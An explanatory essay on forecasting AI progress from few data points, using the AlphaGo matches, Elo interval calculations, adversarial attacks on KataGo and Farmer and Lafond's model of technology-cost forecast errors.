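# Forecasting AI progress from a handful of observations, with the AlphaGo matches as the main case

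## The two AlphaGo matches and what counts as an observation

AlphaGo is a computer program that DeepMind, a British AI company Google bought in 2014, built to play the board game Go. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to nil, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. In the weeks before the second match, forecasters had only one match against a human to work from. Afterwards many people used the two results as evidence of how quickly AI as a whole was advancing. The matches illustrate a general difficulty in forecasting AI. There are usually few measurements of the newest systems, and people want forecasts before more of them arrive.

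### Go, its ranks and the Elo scale

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround empty space and capture each other's stones. The rules are short, but there are too many possible games for a program to play well by working through every sequence of moves. *AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016), DeepMind's announcement of its Go program, puts the search space at more than a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) times that of chess.

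Go players measure strength in ranks. Beginners hold kyu grades, which count down as a player improves. Stronger amateurs hold dan grades, which count up. Professionals have a separate dan scale from 1 to 9, so Fan Hui's professional 2-dan is a far higher grade than an amateur 2-dan. When unequal players meet, the weaker one may start with extra stones on the board. One stone offsets roughly one amateur rank, and players also use "a stone" as a unit of strength.

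Researchers mostly compare programs using Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives their expected score against each other. Players with equal ratings are expected to score equally, and a wider gap means a more lopsided expected result. Ratings come from results against other rated players, so a player with few such results has only a rough rating.

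Before AlphaGo, programs had reached the level of strong amateurs. Diamond and Manning (2016), in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, list several wins over top professionals in 2012 and 2013, all with the program given a head start of three to five stones. In October 2015, the month AlphaGo played Fan Hui, Zen, a leading program, played without a head start and lost 3–1 to an amateur 6-dan, an eleven-time German champion.

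### How AlphaGo worked

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search procedure. One, the policy network, took a board position and proposed likely next moves. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it predicted the human's move 57% of the time, against a previous record of 44%. The network then played thousands of games against versions of itself and improved by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. DeepMind used self-play games like these to train the other, the value network, which took a position and estimated who would win.

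During a game, the program simulated many possible continuations, a technique called Monte Carlo tree search. The policy network narrowed the search to promising moves. The value network estimated the worth of a position without playing it out to the end, so the search could be shallower. AlphaGo then made the move that had done best across the simulations.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo against the best existing Go programs before it looked for a human opponent. On a single machine, AlphaGo lost one game out of 500, and Silver and Hassabis report that it beat the same programs even after giving them four free moves. A version that ran on many machines was even stronger.

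### The matches

| | Fan Hui, formal games | Fan Hui, informal games | Lee Sedol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent's grade | Professional 2-dan | Professional 2-dan | Professional 9-dan |
| Place | London | London | Seoul |
| Dates | 5–9 October 2015 | 5–9 October 2015 | 9–15 March 2016 |
| Thinking time per player | 1 hour | None | 2 hours |
| Overtime | Three 30-second periods | Three 30-second periods | Three 60-second periods |
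| AlphaGo's score | 5–0 | 3–2 | 4–1 |

The London match was held in private. DeepMind recruited Toby Manning, the treasurer of the British Go Association, as an independent referee, and he had to sign a non-disclosure agreement before learning what the job was. His report, *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, describes formal games in the mornings and faster ones in the afternoons, with a DeepMind researcher, Aja Huang, placing the program's stones on an ordinary board. AlphaGo won the first formal game narrowly on points, and Fan resigned the other four.

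DeepMind announced the result on 27 January 2016, together with a paper in *Nature*. The public heard the formal score, reported as "five games to nil" in PBS's *Google artificial intelligence beats champion at world's most complicated board game* (2016). Miles Brundage, who had already written about how to model progress in AI, published a longer assessment on the eve of the Lee match. His essay, *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, also reports Fan's two wins in the informal games, the kind of detail that press accounts often left out.

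DeepMind used different versions of AlphaGo in London and Seoul. Huang (2016), announcing the news to a mailing list for Go programmers in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, apologised in advance for slow replies because he was busy preparing AlphaGo for the Seoul match. DeepMind hired Fan Hui to help. By March the team had improved the policy network, the value network and the search, and had moved the program to chips that Google designed for neural networks. Okun, reporting from a Go summit in China in 2017, calls the two versions AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee. They shared a basic design, with policy and value networks whose training drew on human games.

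The Seoul match was public and had a prize of one million dollars, and all five games were to be played whatever the score. Hassabis (2016) kept a running account of it in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo won the match by winning the first three games. In the fourth, on 13 March, it held a strong position until Lee's 78th move, which professional commentators called brilliant. AlphaGo replied with a mistake, and Lee won. The fifth game stayed close until Lee resigned after 280 moves.

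### Games, versions and projects

People have used these results to judge how strong a particular version of AlphaGo was, how fast the program was improving, and how fast AI in general was improving. The two matches provide very different amounts of evidence about each.

Each game counts as one observation of the October version's strength. AlphaGo won eight of its ten games against Fan Hui. Those games give somewhat less evidence than ten separate trials would, because they were not independent. Fan repeated some openings. According to Manning, the first 13 moves of the fourth formal game had already appeared in an afternoon game, and the opening of the fifth had appeared in two. In the third game Fan blundered when he had a chance to settle the result in his favour, and was so upset that he had to go for a walk, with two formal games still to play that week. The Seoul games were not independent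 either, since Lee changed his approach as the match went on, and one commentator thought that by the fourth game he could read AlphaGo better.

A forecaster also has to decide which games to pool. Fan thought that he would do better with longer time limits. But he won two of the five games in which he had almost no time to think and none of the five formal games, in which he had an hour. The extra time may have helped the program more than it helped him, or the difference may have been luck, which five games at each time limit are too few to rule out. Someone estimating how the October version would have fared at Lee's two-hour limit could reasonably give the formal games more weight, but that choice requires a judgement about Go and the program as well as the scores. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who reviewed four of the formal games, thought that AlphaGo was stronger than Fan but could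 not tell by how much.

In the study of trends, an observation (or data point) is one measurement of one system at one date. The ten games against AlphaGo Fan all tested one version of the program, so they make one observation, however they are weighed. A hundred more games would have measured that version's strength more precisely, but they would have given no information about how strong the program would be in March.

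To learn how fast AlphaGo was improving, one has to count versions, and that record is much shorter. Before the Lee match in Seoul, only one version had a public result against a human. A forecaster in February 2016 therefore could not calculate AlphaGo's rate of improvement from its own matches, and had to borrow a rate from older programs or guess what DeepMind's engineers could do in five months. The Lee match added a second version, which was enough to calculate one average rate but not to check whether the rate was steady, rising or falling.

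Even that single rate has to be measured on a common scale. AlphaGo won the first match 5–0 and the second 4–1, but the lower score doesn't mean it had become weaker, because the second opponent was far stronger. Elo ratings account for opponents' strength, and DeepMind later rated the March version well above its predecessor.

A version's strength also depends on its hardware. DeepMind tested the October program on several sets of hardware, allowing two seconds per move. Brundage points out that the program was rated around 2,200 Elo on the smallest set-up, with one graphics processor, and well over 3,000 on the largest, with 280. Hardware alone made a difference roughly equal to the gap between an amateur and a professional. An observation therefore needs to include the hardware and thinking time along with the program's name. Otherwise, a line through two points may combine gains from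 better methods and bigger computers, and a forecaster who extends it will not know which of the two has to continue for the forecast to hold.

For questions about AI in general, the two matches count as one observation. AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee came from the same project, with the same team, the same game and much the same design, so the second match added little evidence. Brundage argued that nobody could infer general progress from the result without first adjusting for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo had 15 to 20 people working on it, while Facebook's Go program had one or two. AlphaGo also used far more computing power than any earlier Go program known to him, and it learned from a large collection of human games. We should expect some progress when that much talent and money goes into a problem, so the size of the jump partly reflects what DeepMind put in.

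Brundage did not conclude that the result was uninformative, and that seems right, because one success is enough to show that something is possible. AlphaGo showed that deep reinforcement learning could use more data and much more hardware, and that a concentrated effort could succeed on a problem considered difficult. But a single success does not show how many equally ambitious projects failed, or on how many problems the same methods would have stalled, and people were discussing AlphaGo in the first place because it had won.

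The broader reading of the match has lasted. In *From games to biology and beyond*, written for the tenth anniversary of the Seoul match, Hassabis (2026) calls it the beginning of the modern era in AI and traces later DeepMind systems back to it, including AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, and AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements. These systems are fair evidence that the approach carried over to other fields, but each is a separate, later project that a forecaster could not have observed in March 2016. The list is also the developer's own selection of its successes, so it is a poor sample for estimating how often such methods work.

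### Extrapolation, horizon and prior

Extrapolation means extending a pattern in past measurements to dates or levels that nobody has measured yet. In 2011, for example, the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in computer Go and predicted superhuman play within four years, a forecast that Brundage counts as one year off. Every extrapolation assumes that whatever produced the pattern will continue. With many observations, one can at least check whether it has done so in the past.

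The forecast horizon is the time between the last measurement and the date being forecast. Yamashita's was four years. The horizon matters mainly relative to the length of the record. By the end of the Seoul match, AlphaGo's own record covered five months, so a one-year forecast of its strength would have had a horizon more than twice as long as the record.

A prior is the set of probabilities a forecaster assigns before seeing a new observation. Suppose two people hear in January 2016 that AlphaGo has beaten Fan Hui 5–0. One has watched Go programs struggle for decades. The other has watched neural networks overtake people on some tests of image recognition and knows how much computing power Google has. They may give Lee Sedol quite different chances against AlphaGo even if both interpret the score correctly, because one observation is too little to outweigh what each believed beforehand.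 A long series of results would bring their forecasts closer together.

Several kinds of evidence help show how much can be concluded from a record as short as AlphaGo's. Researchers can calculate which playing strengths are compatible with a score of 5–0 or 4–1. They can also take long historical series for older technologies, forecast the later part of each series using only the earlier part, and measure the error. For Go itself, there are the predictions people made around the two matches and later measurements of how the programs improved. The AI trend lines of 2025 and 2026, some of which rest on a handful of models, pose the same problem, but their outcomes aren't known yet. There are also formal methods for combining a short record with a prior, which forecasters have to do when they have too few observations, whether or not they realize it.

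## What five games reveal about playing strength

Many different playing strengths could produce a score of 5–0 or 4–1. To find out which ones, statisticians usually assume that one player has the same probability of winning every game, regardless of the other results. They estimate that probability from the score and convert it into a difference in Elo rating. Later experiments with Go programs found cases in which this assumption fails badly.

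### Converting between ratings and winning chances

If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, the Elo formula gives the first player's expected score per game:

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

White received 7.5 points in Seoul as compensation for moving second. The half point rules out ties, so a player's expected score is the probability of winning. That probability is 50% when the ratings are equal, 64% with a rating lead of 100 points, 76% with 200 and 91% with 400.

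Solving the formula for D gives the inverse:

D = 400 × log10(p / (1 − p))

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of winning, so every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. Small differences between high percentages can therefore reflect large differences in strength. For example, going from 91% to 99% takes another 400 points. A perfect score corresponds to no finite rating difference, so a 5–0 result on its own has no sensible point estimate on the Elo scale.

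### The range of strengths behind each score

An interval estimate is more useful here. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, method keeps every value of p, the probability of winning a game, for which the observed score would not be too unlikely. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the p at which a result at least as good as the observed one would happen 2.5% of the time. After a 5–0 win, solving p⁵ = 0.025 gives a lower limit of 47.8%. The upper limit is the p at which a result at least as bad would happen 2.5% of the time. After a 4–1 win, the chance of losing at least one game is 1 − p⁵, and setting it to 0.025 gives an upper limit of 99.5%.

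| AlphaGo's score | Opponent | 95% interval for p | Elo difference from that opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Fan Hui, formal games | 48% to 100% | −15 to no upper limit |
| 8–2 | Fan Hui, all games | 44% to 97% | −39 to +635 (point estimate +241) |
| 4–1 | Lee Sedol | 28% to 99.5% | −161 to +918 (point estimate +241) |

By this standard, none of the three scores establishes that AlphaGo was stronger than its opponent. An equal opponent would lose 5–0 once in 32 matches, or 3.1% of the time, which is just above the 2.5% cut-off. A 5–0 score is therefore fairly strong evidence against equality, but weaker than many people would expect. The 4–1 score is weaker evidence still, because an equal player would do at least that well in six matches out of 32.

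Adding the informal games to the formal ones in the Fan Hui record slightly reduces the interval's lower limit and gives it an upper limit of +635. Fan's two wins, both in informal games, are the only results in the October record that limit how strong the program could have been. A forecaster who counts only the formal games therefore has no upper limit on the program's strength.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a program for an online strategy game that won 946 of 1,147 rated games, a win rate of 82.5%, plus or minus 2.2 percentage points. AlphaGo's win rate in Seoul was similar, at 80%, but it played only five games, so the interval around that rate covers more than 70 percentage points.

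### Laplace's rule for the next game

Someone who only wants the probability of winning the next game can use Laplace's rule of succession, which gives (s + 1) / (n + 2) after s wins in n games. That is 6/7, or about 86%, after 5–0, and 5/7, or about 71%, after 4–1.

The rule avoids the absurd conclusion that five wins make a sixth certain by assuming, before any games, that every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On the Elo scale, this prior puts half of the probability within 191 points of equality, so it is less neutral than it sounds. It also makes all six possible scores in a five-game match equally likely, so a close match, 3–2 either way, has a probability of one in three.

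There were reasons to doubt that prior in AlphaGo's case. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, pointed out that DeepMind had fixed the date of the Seoul match in advance, so it would have been a coincidence for the program to be almost exactly as strong as Lee on that date. In *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* (2016), he recalled tweeting during the first game that he would be most surprised if the winner took only three games. A prior that reflects this view puts more weight on very low and very high values of p. One standard version, the Jeffreys prior, raises the forecast after 5–0 from 6/7 to 11/12. The difference is modest for one game but grows over a series. Laplace's rule gives only a 6/11 chance that the winner of a 5–0 match would win the next five games.

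### From Fan Hui to Lee Sedol

All of these calculations compare AlphaGo with the opponent it played. The October games contain no direct information about Lee, so a forecaster had to use human ratings, first estimating AlphaGo's lead over Fan and then subtracting Lee's lead over Fan.

Brundage placed Lee at around 3,500 Elo. Assuming a round 600-point gap between Lee and Fan, the 5–0 score puts AlphaGo at most 615 points below Lee and sets no upper limit, so its chance of winning a game against him could be anywhere from 3% to nearly 100%. The full 8–2 record, which includes the informal games, gives a range from 639 points below Lee to 35 points above, or a chance of about 2% to 55%. A forecaster could have defended almost any forecast without the informal games, but counting them would have made Lee the favourite over most of the range. Both ranges describe the October version of AlphaGo,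 without the changes DeepMind made before March.

Errors in the human ratings also affect the forecast. Rating systems compare players who have never met by using their results against shared opponents. If European and Korean professionals seldom play each other, the estimated gap between the two groups is based on few games, and an error of 100 points in that gap shifts the forecast by 100 points.

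The calculation also assumes that rating differences add up, so that a player 200 points above Fan is 400 below Lee. This is often a good approximation among people who play in a similar way. Before the Seoul match, AlphaGo had a published record against only one human, so nobody outside DeepMind could check whether the assumption held for the program.

### Why a one-sided score gives no ceiling

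The 5–0 score sets no upper limit on the winner's strength because, once a player is far enough ahead, being stronger barely changes the expected score. A player 200 points stronger than Fan would beat him 5–0 in a quarter of matches, a player 400 points stronger in 62%, and a player 800 points stronger in 95%. From the score alone, we can rule out only those levels of strength at which winning every game would have been unlikely.

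The margin of victory in each game is a poor guide to AlphaGo's strength. Yudkowsky noted that the program maximised its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so it would choose a nearly certain win by half a point over a less certain win by twenty. Before the fourth game he argued that, for all anyone could tell, AlphaGo might have beaten Lee even after giving him a one-stone handicap.

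Games against stronger opponents would put an upper limit on estimates of AlphaGo's strength, and DeepMind could run such games by playing the current AlphaGo against the October version. Brundage thought Hassabis's confidence before the match might reflect results from games like these, which outsiders could not see.

A handicap can also help by bringing the expected score closer to even. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, and won two games out of three. Some analysts had suggested that a human might need six stones, and Shin's two wins are evidence against that. But with only three games, the exact 95% interval for his chance of winning a game under those conditions runs from 9% to 99%.

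Shin said that he could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones. According to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with the same handicap. Those practice results should also lower the estimate. Computer estimates on the broadcast gave him a 99% chance of winning at the start of a game, because two stones are worth about 18 points. If that had been his real chance, he would have lost at least one of three games only 3% of the time. The 99% figure was presumably for a game in which both sides play as well as the program, but Shin had to hold the lead as a human.

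### Game four and the case for uneven strength

The intervals above assume that the games were independent, but the games in London and Seoul were not. If two results from the same match have a correlation of r, then n games give about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With an illustrative correlation of 0.1, ten games give about as much information as five independent ones, and a hundred give about as much as nine. The true intervals for AlphaGo are therefore probably wider than those in the table.

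The assumption that a single number can describe a player's strength is a bigger problem. Lee's win in the fourth game has two possible explanations. AlphaGo may have been moderately stronger than Lee, with roughly an 80% chance of winning every game. Or it may have been far stronger in most positions but badly misjudged a few, one of which Lee reached. Either could produce a 4–1 score and the same point estimate of +241.

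Yudkowsky favoured the second account. He had written most of his essay while AlphaGo was winning, and he conceded that the loss undercut part of it. But he still thought AlphaGo was more likely to be "superhuman with bugs" than only slightly better than Lee. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether the bug was superficial or fundamental.

One loss is not enough to show whether AlphaGo had a specific weakness or just a steady chance of losing each game. Even a steady player with a 400-point lead would drop at least one game in 38% of five-game matches, so the loss needs no special explanation. AlphaGo's play is still some evidence of a specific weakness, since it went from a strong position to a lost one after a single unexpected move. The two explanations lead to different forecasts for a rematch. If AlphaGo's chance of winning each game was a steady 80%, Lee could expect to win about one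 game in five. If he had found a weakness that he could reproduce, he might win far more often without becoming a better player in general.

### Weak programs that beat KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) later tested whether strong Go programs have weaknesses of this kind, using far more games than a human match allows. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained programs called adversaries solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network on any position but could not see the network's weights.

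The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers prevented this with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and this one got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

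This cyclic attack worked even when KataGo searched deeply. Go programmers measure search in visits, roughly the number of times the program examines a position before choosing a move. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which the researchers judged KataGo much stronger than the best humans, and 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the game records and, without computer help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server.

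The adversary was nevertheless a poor Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Taken alone, its 97.3% win rate puts it about 620 Elo points above KataGo. The amateurs who beat it should then be stronger still, yet KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play. No set of Elo ratings can fit all three results, because the players beat each other in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from cyclic positions. The old adversary then won none of its 50 games against one of the new networks, which played with 32 visits. The exact interval for that win rate goes up to only 7%. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against the same network, even when the network used 4,096 visits. The original interval was a fair estimate of the old adversary's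 chances, but it didn't apply to an adversary that could adapt to the new networks.

In a larger follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences. They examined later KataGo networks trained on hand-picked cyclic positions, and ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other. They also built a Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network, in case KataGo's usual design caused the vulnerability. They trained new attackers against every defended program.

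| Defence | New attack | Attacker's win rate | Defender's visits per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, not cyclic | 91% | 512 |
| Hand-picked positions, December 2023 network | Cyclic | 65% | 4,096 |
| Hand-picked positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, last attacker in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
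| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 78% | 65,536 |

The defences made attacks harder, and so did more search. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. FAR.AI, the research organisation behind much of this work, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the attacker with a 65% win rate won only 27% of games when the December 2023 network used 65,536 visits. But no defence stopped newly trained attackers altogether, and several of these attackers needed only a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defender. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a fixed attack took little computing power, so stopping a known attack is weak evidence that a defence will stop a new one.

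In a later paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues combined transformer layers with the layers that Go programs traditionally use, which cut what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. However, they measured this on 24 games supplied by Wang's team and did not train a fresh adversary against the new design. The result is a promising improvement in how a network reads circular groups, but an attacker that could adapt to the design would be a harder test. KataGo began moving to transformer networks in the summer of 2026. These play better than its earlier networks, but the failure of the 2024 transformer is a reason not to assume that the new design alone removes the weakness.

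The experiments don't show what went wrong in AlphaGo's fourth game, since AlphaGo was a different program and Lee had no adversary to learn from. They do make the second account of that game more plausible, because they show that a program can be far above human level on average and still lose to a much weaker player who knows how to exploit its weaknesses. The result of a match depends on both the program's usual strength and whether the opponent happens to find a weakness, and five games against one opponent are a poor measure of either.

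### How many games would be enough

If the simple model did hold, a longer match would narrow the interval at a predictable rate. For a reasonably long match, the 95% interval extends about 340 / √(n × p × (1 − p)) Elo points either side of the estimate, where n is the number of games and p is one player's chance of winning each game. Narrowing it to 100 points either side takes about 11.6 / (p × (1 − p)) games.

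Narrowing the interval to ±100 points takes about 47 games between evenly matched players. It takes about 73 if one player wins 80% of the time, as AlphaGo did in Seoul, and about 129 if one wins 90%. At 99% it takes close to 1,200, because nearly all of the information comes from the rare losses. Halving the interval to ±50 points would take four times as many games. Matches against opponents of similar strength, or with a suitable handicap, therefore give more information per game than a series of easy wins.

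Programs can easily play this many games against each other. KataGo's training site bases its ratings on more than 2.1 million games. But according to the site, the ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks, and more games of the same kind would not remove this error. Games against humans take much longer to collect. At the pace of the Seoul match, five games in seven days, 73 games would have taken more than three months, and Lee had already changed his approach within the first week.

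## How forecast error grows when a trend rests on few points

It takes at least two points to give a trend a slope, but a line fits any two points exactly, so they provide no evidence of how far results usually stray from it. A third point can fall off the line through the other two, and its distance from that line is the first rough measure of how unsteady progress has been.

Calculating how much each further point improves a forecast requires an assumption about how progress varies from year to year. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made such an assumption for the falling costs of technologies, derived the size of the forecast errors from it, and checked the result against historical data.

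### A random walk with drift

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Many other technologies follow a looser version of it, in which the cost falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. The logarithm of the cost then falls along a roughly straight line. Farmer and Lafond describe its movement from one year to the next as a random walk with drift:

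y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y(t) is the logarithm of the cost in year t, and μ is the drift, the average change per year. The last term, n(t), is a random shock. They assume that the shocks are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of K, which measures how noisy progress is. For solar panels, they estimate a drift of −0.10, or a fall of about 10% a year, and a K of 0.15, so in a typical year the random part of the change in cost was larger than the trend.

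A more common approach is to fit a straight line to the whole series by regression. This treats each year's deviation as temporary, so a technology that is unusually cheap this year should return to the line next year. In a random walk, shocks are permanent, so a forecaster starts from the latest observation, and the uncertainty grows with the horizon even if the drift is known exactly. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than regression, especially over short horizons.

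They estimate the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, which takes m + 1 observations. When the changes are added together, all the values in between cancel:

estimated μ = (y(t) − y(t − m)) / m

The estimated drift depends only on the first and last observations. The forecast cost τ years ahead is the latest observation plus the estimated drift multiplied by τ.

### Two sources of error

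A forecast made in this way can miss because the estimated drift is wrong or because new shocks arrive after the last observation. Subtracting the forecast from the actual outcome separates the two:

error = τ × (true μ − estimated μ) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each future shock has a variance of K². The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to τK² over τ years.

The estimated drift is an average of m changes, each with a variance of K², so the variance of the estimate is K²/m. The forecast multiplies the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ² and gives τ²K²/m. The past shocks that distort the estimate have no connection with the future ones, so we can add the two variances:

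error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

A longer record shrinks the τ²/m term but not the τ term. The two are equal when the horizon is as long as the record. At longer horizons, most of the error comes from misestimating the drift, and the typical error grows almost in proportion to the horizon. At horizons much shorter than the record, it grows only with the square root of the horizon.

For a forecast five years ahead, the formula gives the following values.

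| Past changes (m) | Observations | Future shocks (τ) | Error in the drift (τ²/m) | Error variance, in units of K² | Typical error, in units of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 30 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 21 | 5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 |

The first few extra observations reduce the error most. Going from two observations to six cuts the typical error by 42%, and adding another fifteen cuts it by a further 21%. With a K of 0.15, as for solar panels, a forecaster with two yearly prices would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.3 after five years. With 21 prices, the factor would be about 1.5.

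Under this model, a longer record improves the estimate of drift, but more frequent measurement over the same period does not. If someone records a cost every month for five years instead of once a year, there are 60 changes instead of five, but the estimated drift still depends on the same two end points. The error variance for the next five years therefore stays at 10K², with K still measured per year. The monthly figures do improve the estimate of K.

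### Estimating the noise from the same record

The table's figures apply only if the forecaster knows K, which usually has to be estimated from the same short record as the drift. To estimate K, Farmer and Lafond add up the squared differences between each yearly change and the average change, then divide by m − 1. With two observations there is only one change, which equals the average, so the calculation becomes zero divided by zero. A forecaster with two observations therefore needs K from another source to get the table's 30.

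With a few more observations, K can be estimated, but the estimate may be far too low by chance. Three or four changes that happen to be similar will make a technology look much steadier than it is. When Farmer and Lafond measure the forecast error in units of the estimated K, the expected squared error is larger than before:

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

This penalty is small for long records. When m is 20, it adds 12%, which raises the 6.25 in the table to about 7. It doubles the expected squared error when m is 5, from 10 to 20, and triples it when m is 4. The formula only works for m above 3, because with two or three changes the estimated K is so often close to zero that the expected squared error is infinite.

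We can still calculate a 95% interval from so few changes, because the errors follow a known distribution, Student's t with m − 1 degrees of freedom. For a five-year forecast, the interval extends 5.2 times the estimated K on either side when m is 20, and 8.8 times when m is 5. When m is 2 (three observations), it extends 53 times the estimated K, which is too wide to be of any use. If the estimated K were 0.15, for example, the upper end would be nearly 3,000 times the central forecast.

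### Hindcasts on 53 technologies

All of this depends on costs behaving like a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond tested that assumption with hindcasts, in which they hid the later part of each historical series, forecast it from the earlier part, and compared the forecast with the actual data.

They started with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Many are industrial chemicals, and the rest include transistors, hard drives, solar panels, televisions, beer and DNA sequencing. The series are often only 15 or 20 years long. The shortest has eight yearly values, and the longest, for milk in the United States, has 79.

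For each technology, they took six consecutive years, estimated the drift and the noise, K, from those years alone, and forecast every later year in the series, up to 20 years ahead. They then moved the window forward by a year and repeated the process, which produced 6,391 forecasts in all. They divided each error by the K estimated from its own window, which put steady and erratic technologies on the same scale so that the errors could be pooled.

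These forecasts are far from independent because neighbouring windows share most of their data. The researchers therefore used their model to simulate many artificial data sets, with the same number and length of series as the real one, and made the same forecasts on each. This showed how far the real errors could differ from the predicted ones by chance.

The squared errors grew with the horizon roughly as the formula predicts, in proportion to τ + τ²/m. But they were about twice as large as the simple random walk implied, which makes the typical error about 40% larger. The simulations ruled out chance as an explanation for a gap of that size.

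### Persistent shocks and changing trends

Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to autocorrelation, a tendency for one year's shock to resemble the one before. If an unusually good year tends to follow another, six years of data can give a misleading drift more easily, and future shocks are less likely to cancel out. They added a term that carries a fraction θ of each year's shock into the next:

y(t) − y(t − 1) = μ + v(t) + θ × v(t − 1)

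Here v(t) is the new shock in year t. With θ set at 0.63, the predicted errors were close to the actual errors at nearly every horizon from 1 to 20 years, and the differences at one and two years could have been due to chance.

They chose θ = 0.63 because it matched the errors, so the match in their overall size is not an independent test. When they estimated θ directly from the cost series, the weighted average was only 0.25, and with that value the model failed their test of the distribution of errors. Individual estimates were very unreliable because the series were short. It is more impressive that a single value of θ worked for many horizons and the pooled errors had about the right distribution. But they say they cannot tell whether the model is correctly specified, and they suspect that the true θ differs between technologies.

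The model has no term for a trend break, where the drift itself changes. Some of the historical series contain clear breaks, and the hindcast errors include their effects. Farmer and Lafond also tested whether old data become misleading. The errors fell as they lengthened the window from four changes to eight, 12 and 16, about as much as a constant drift would imply, so for these technologies it was best to use the longest record available. If drifts had changed often, a short window that left out older years would have done better.

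Costs had a slight tendency to fall more slowly than forecast at long horizons. This bias was not statistically significant for forecasts up to 11 years ahead, and fewer technologies were left to test beyond that.

The hindcasts are good evidence that error grows with the horizon and shrinks with the length of the record, but they probably somewhat understate the error to expect for a new technology. The researchers excluded 13 technologies, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, because their full records showed no significant improvement. A forecaster with only the first six years of data would not have known which technologies to exclude. The long series also supply a disproportionate share of the forecasts, with milk alone accounting for about a fifth of those up to 20 years ahead. However, giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively.

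Faster progress also tended to be less regular, so a steep early slope is no reason to expect a steady trend. Across the 53 technologies, K was about 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. Milk had a drift of −0.02 and a K of 0.02, while DNA sequencing had a drift of −0.84 and a K of 0.83.

Farmer and Lafond used their model to forecast the price of solar panels. From 33 yearly price changes, they estimated a chance of about 5% that a panel would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. If they had had only five changes, with the same drift and noise, the central forecast would have been the same, but their approximate formula would have given a chance of nearly 19%.

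### AlphaGo's ratings as a two-point trend

Elo ratings are a natural candidate for the same treatment because they are already on a logarithmic scale and there is a precedent for extending them in a straight line. Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) describes a consistent linear rise in the ratings of chess programs over several decades.

By October 2017, DeepMind had rated four successive versions of AlphaGo on a common scale. AlphaGo Master won 60 online games against professionals around the start of 2017, then beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October, learned without human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) charts the approximate ratings, and the online Go forum discussion *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science* lists the exact figures.

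AlphaGo gained 595 points in the five months between the Fan Hui and Lee Sedol matches, or 119 a month. The table projects that rate forward from the March 2016 version.

| Version | Date | Elo rating | Two-point forecast | Forecast minus rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | Used for the slope | – |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | Used for the slope | – |
| AlphaGo Master, online games | Turn of 2017 | 4,858 | 4,870 | +12 |
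| AlphaGo Master, Ke Jie match | May 2017 | 4,858 | 5,440 | +582 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 6,000 | +815 |

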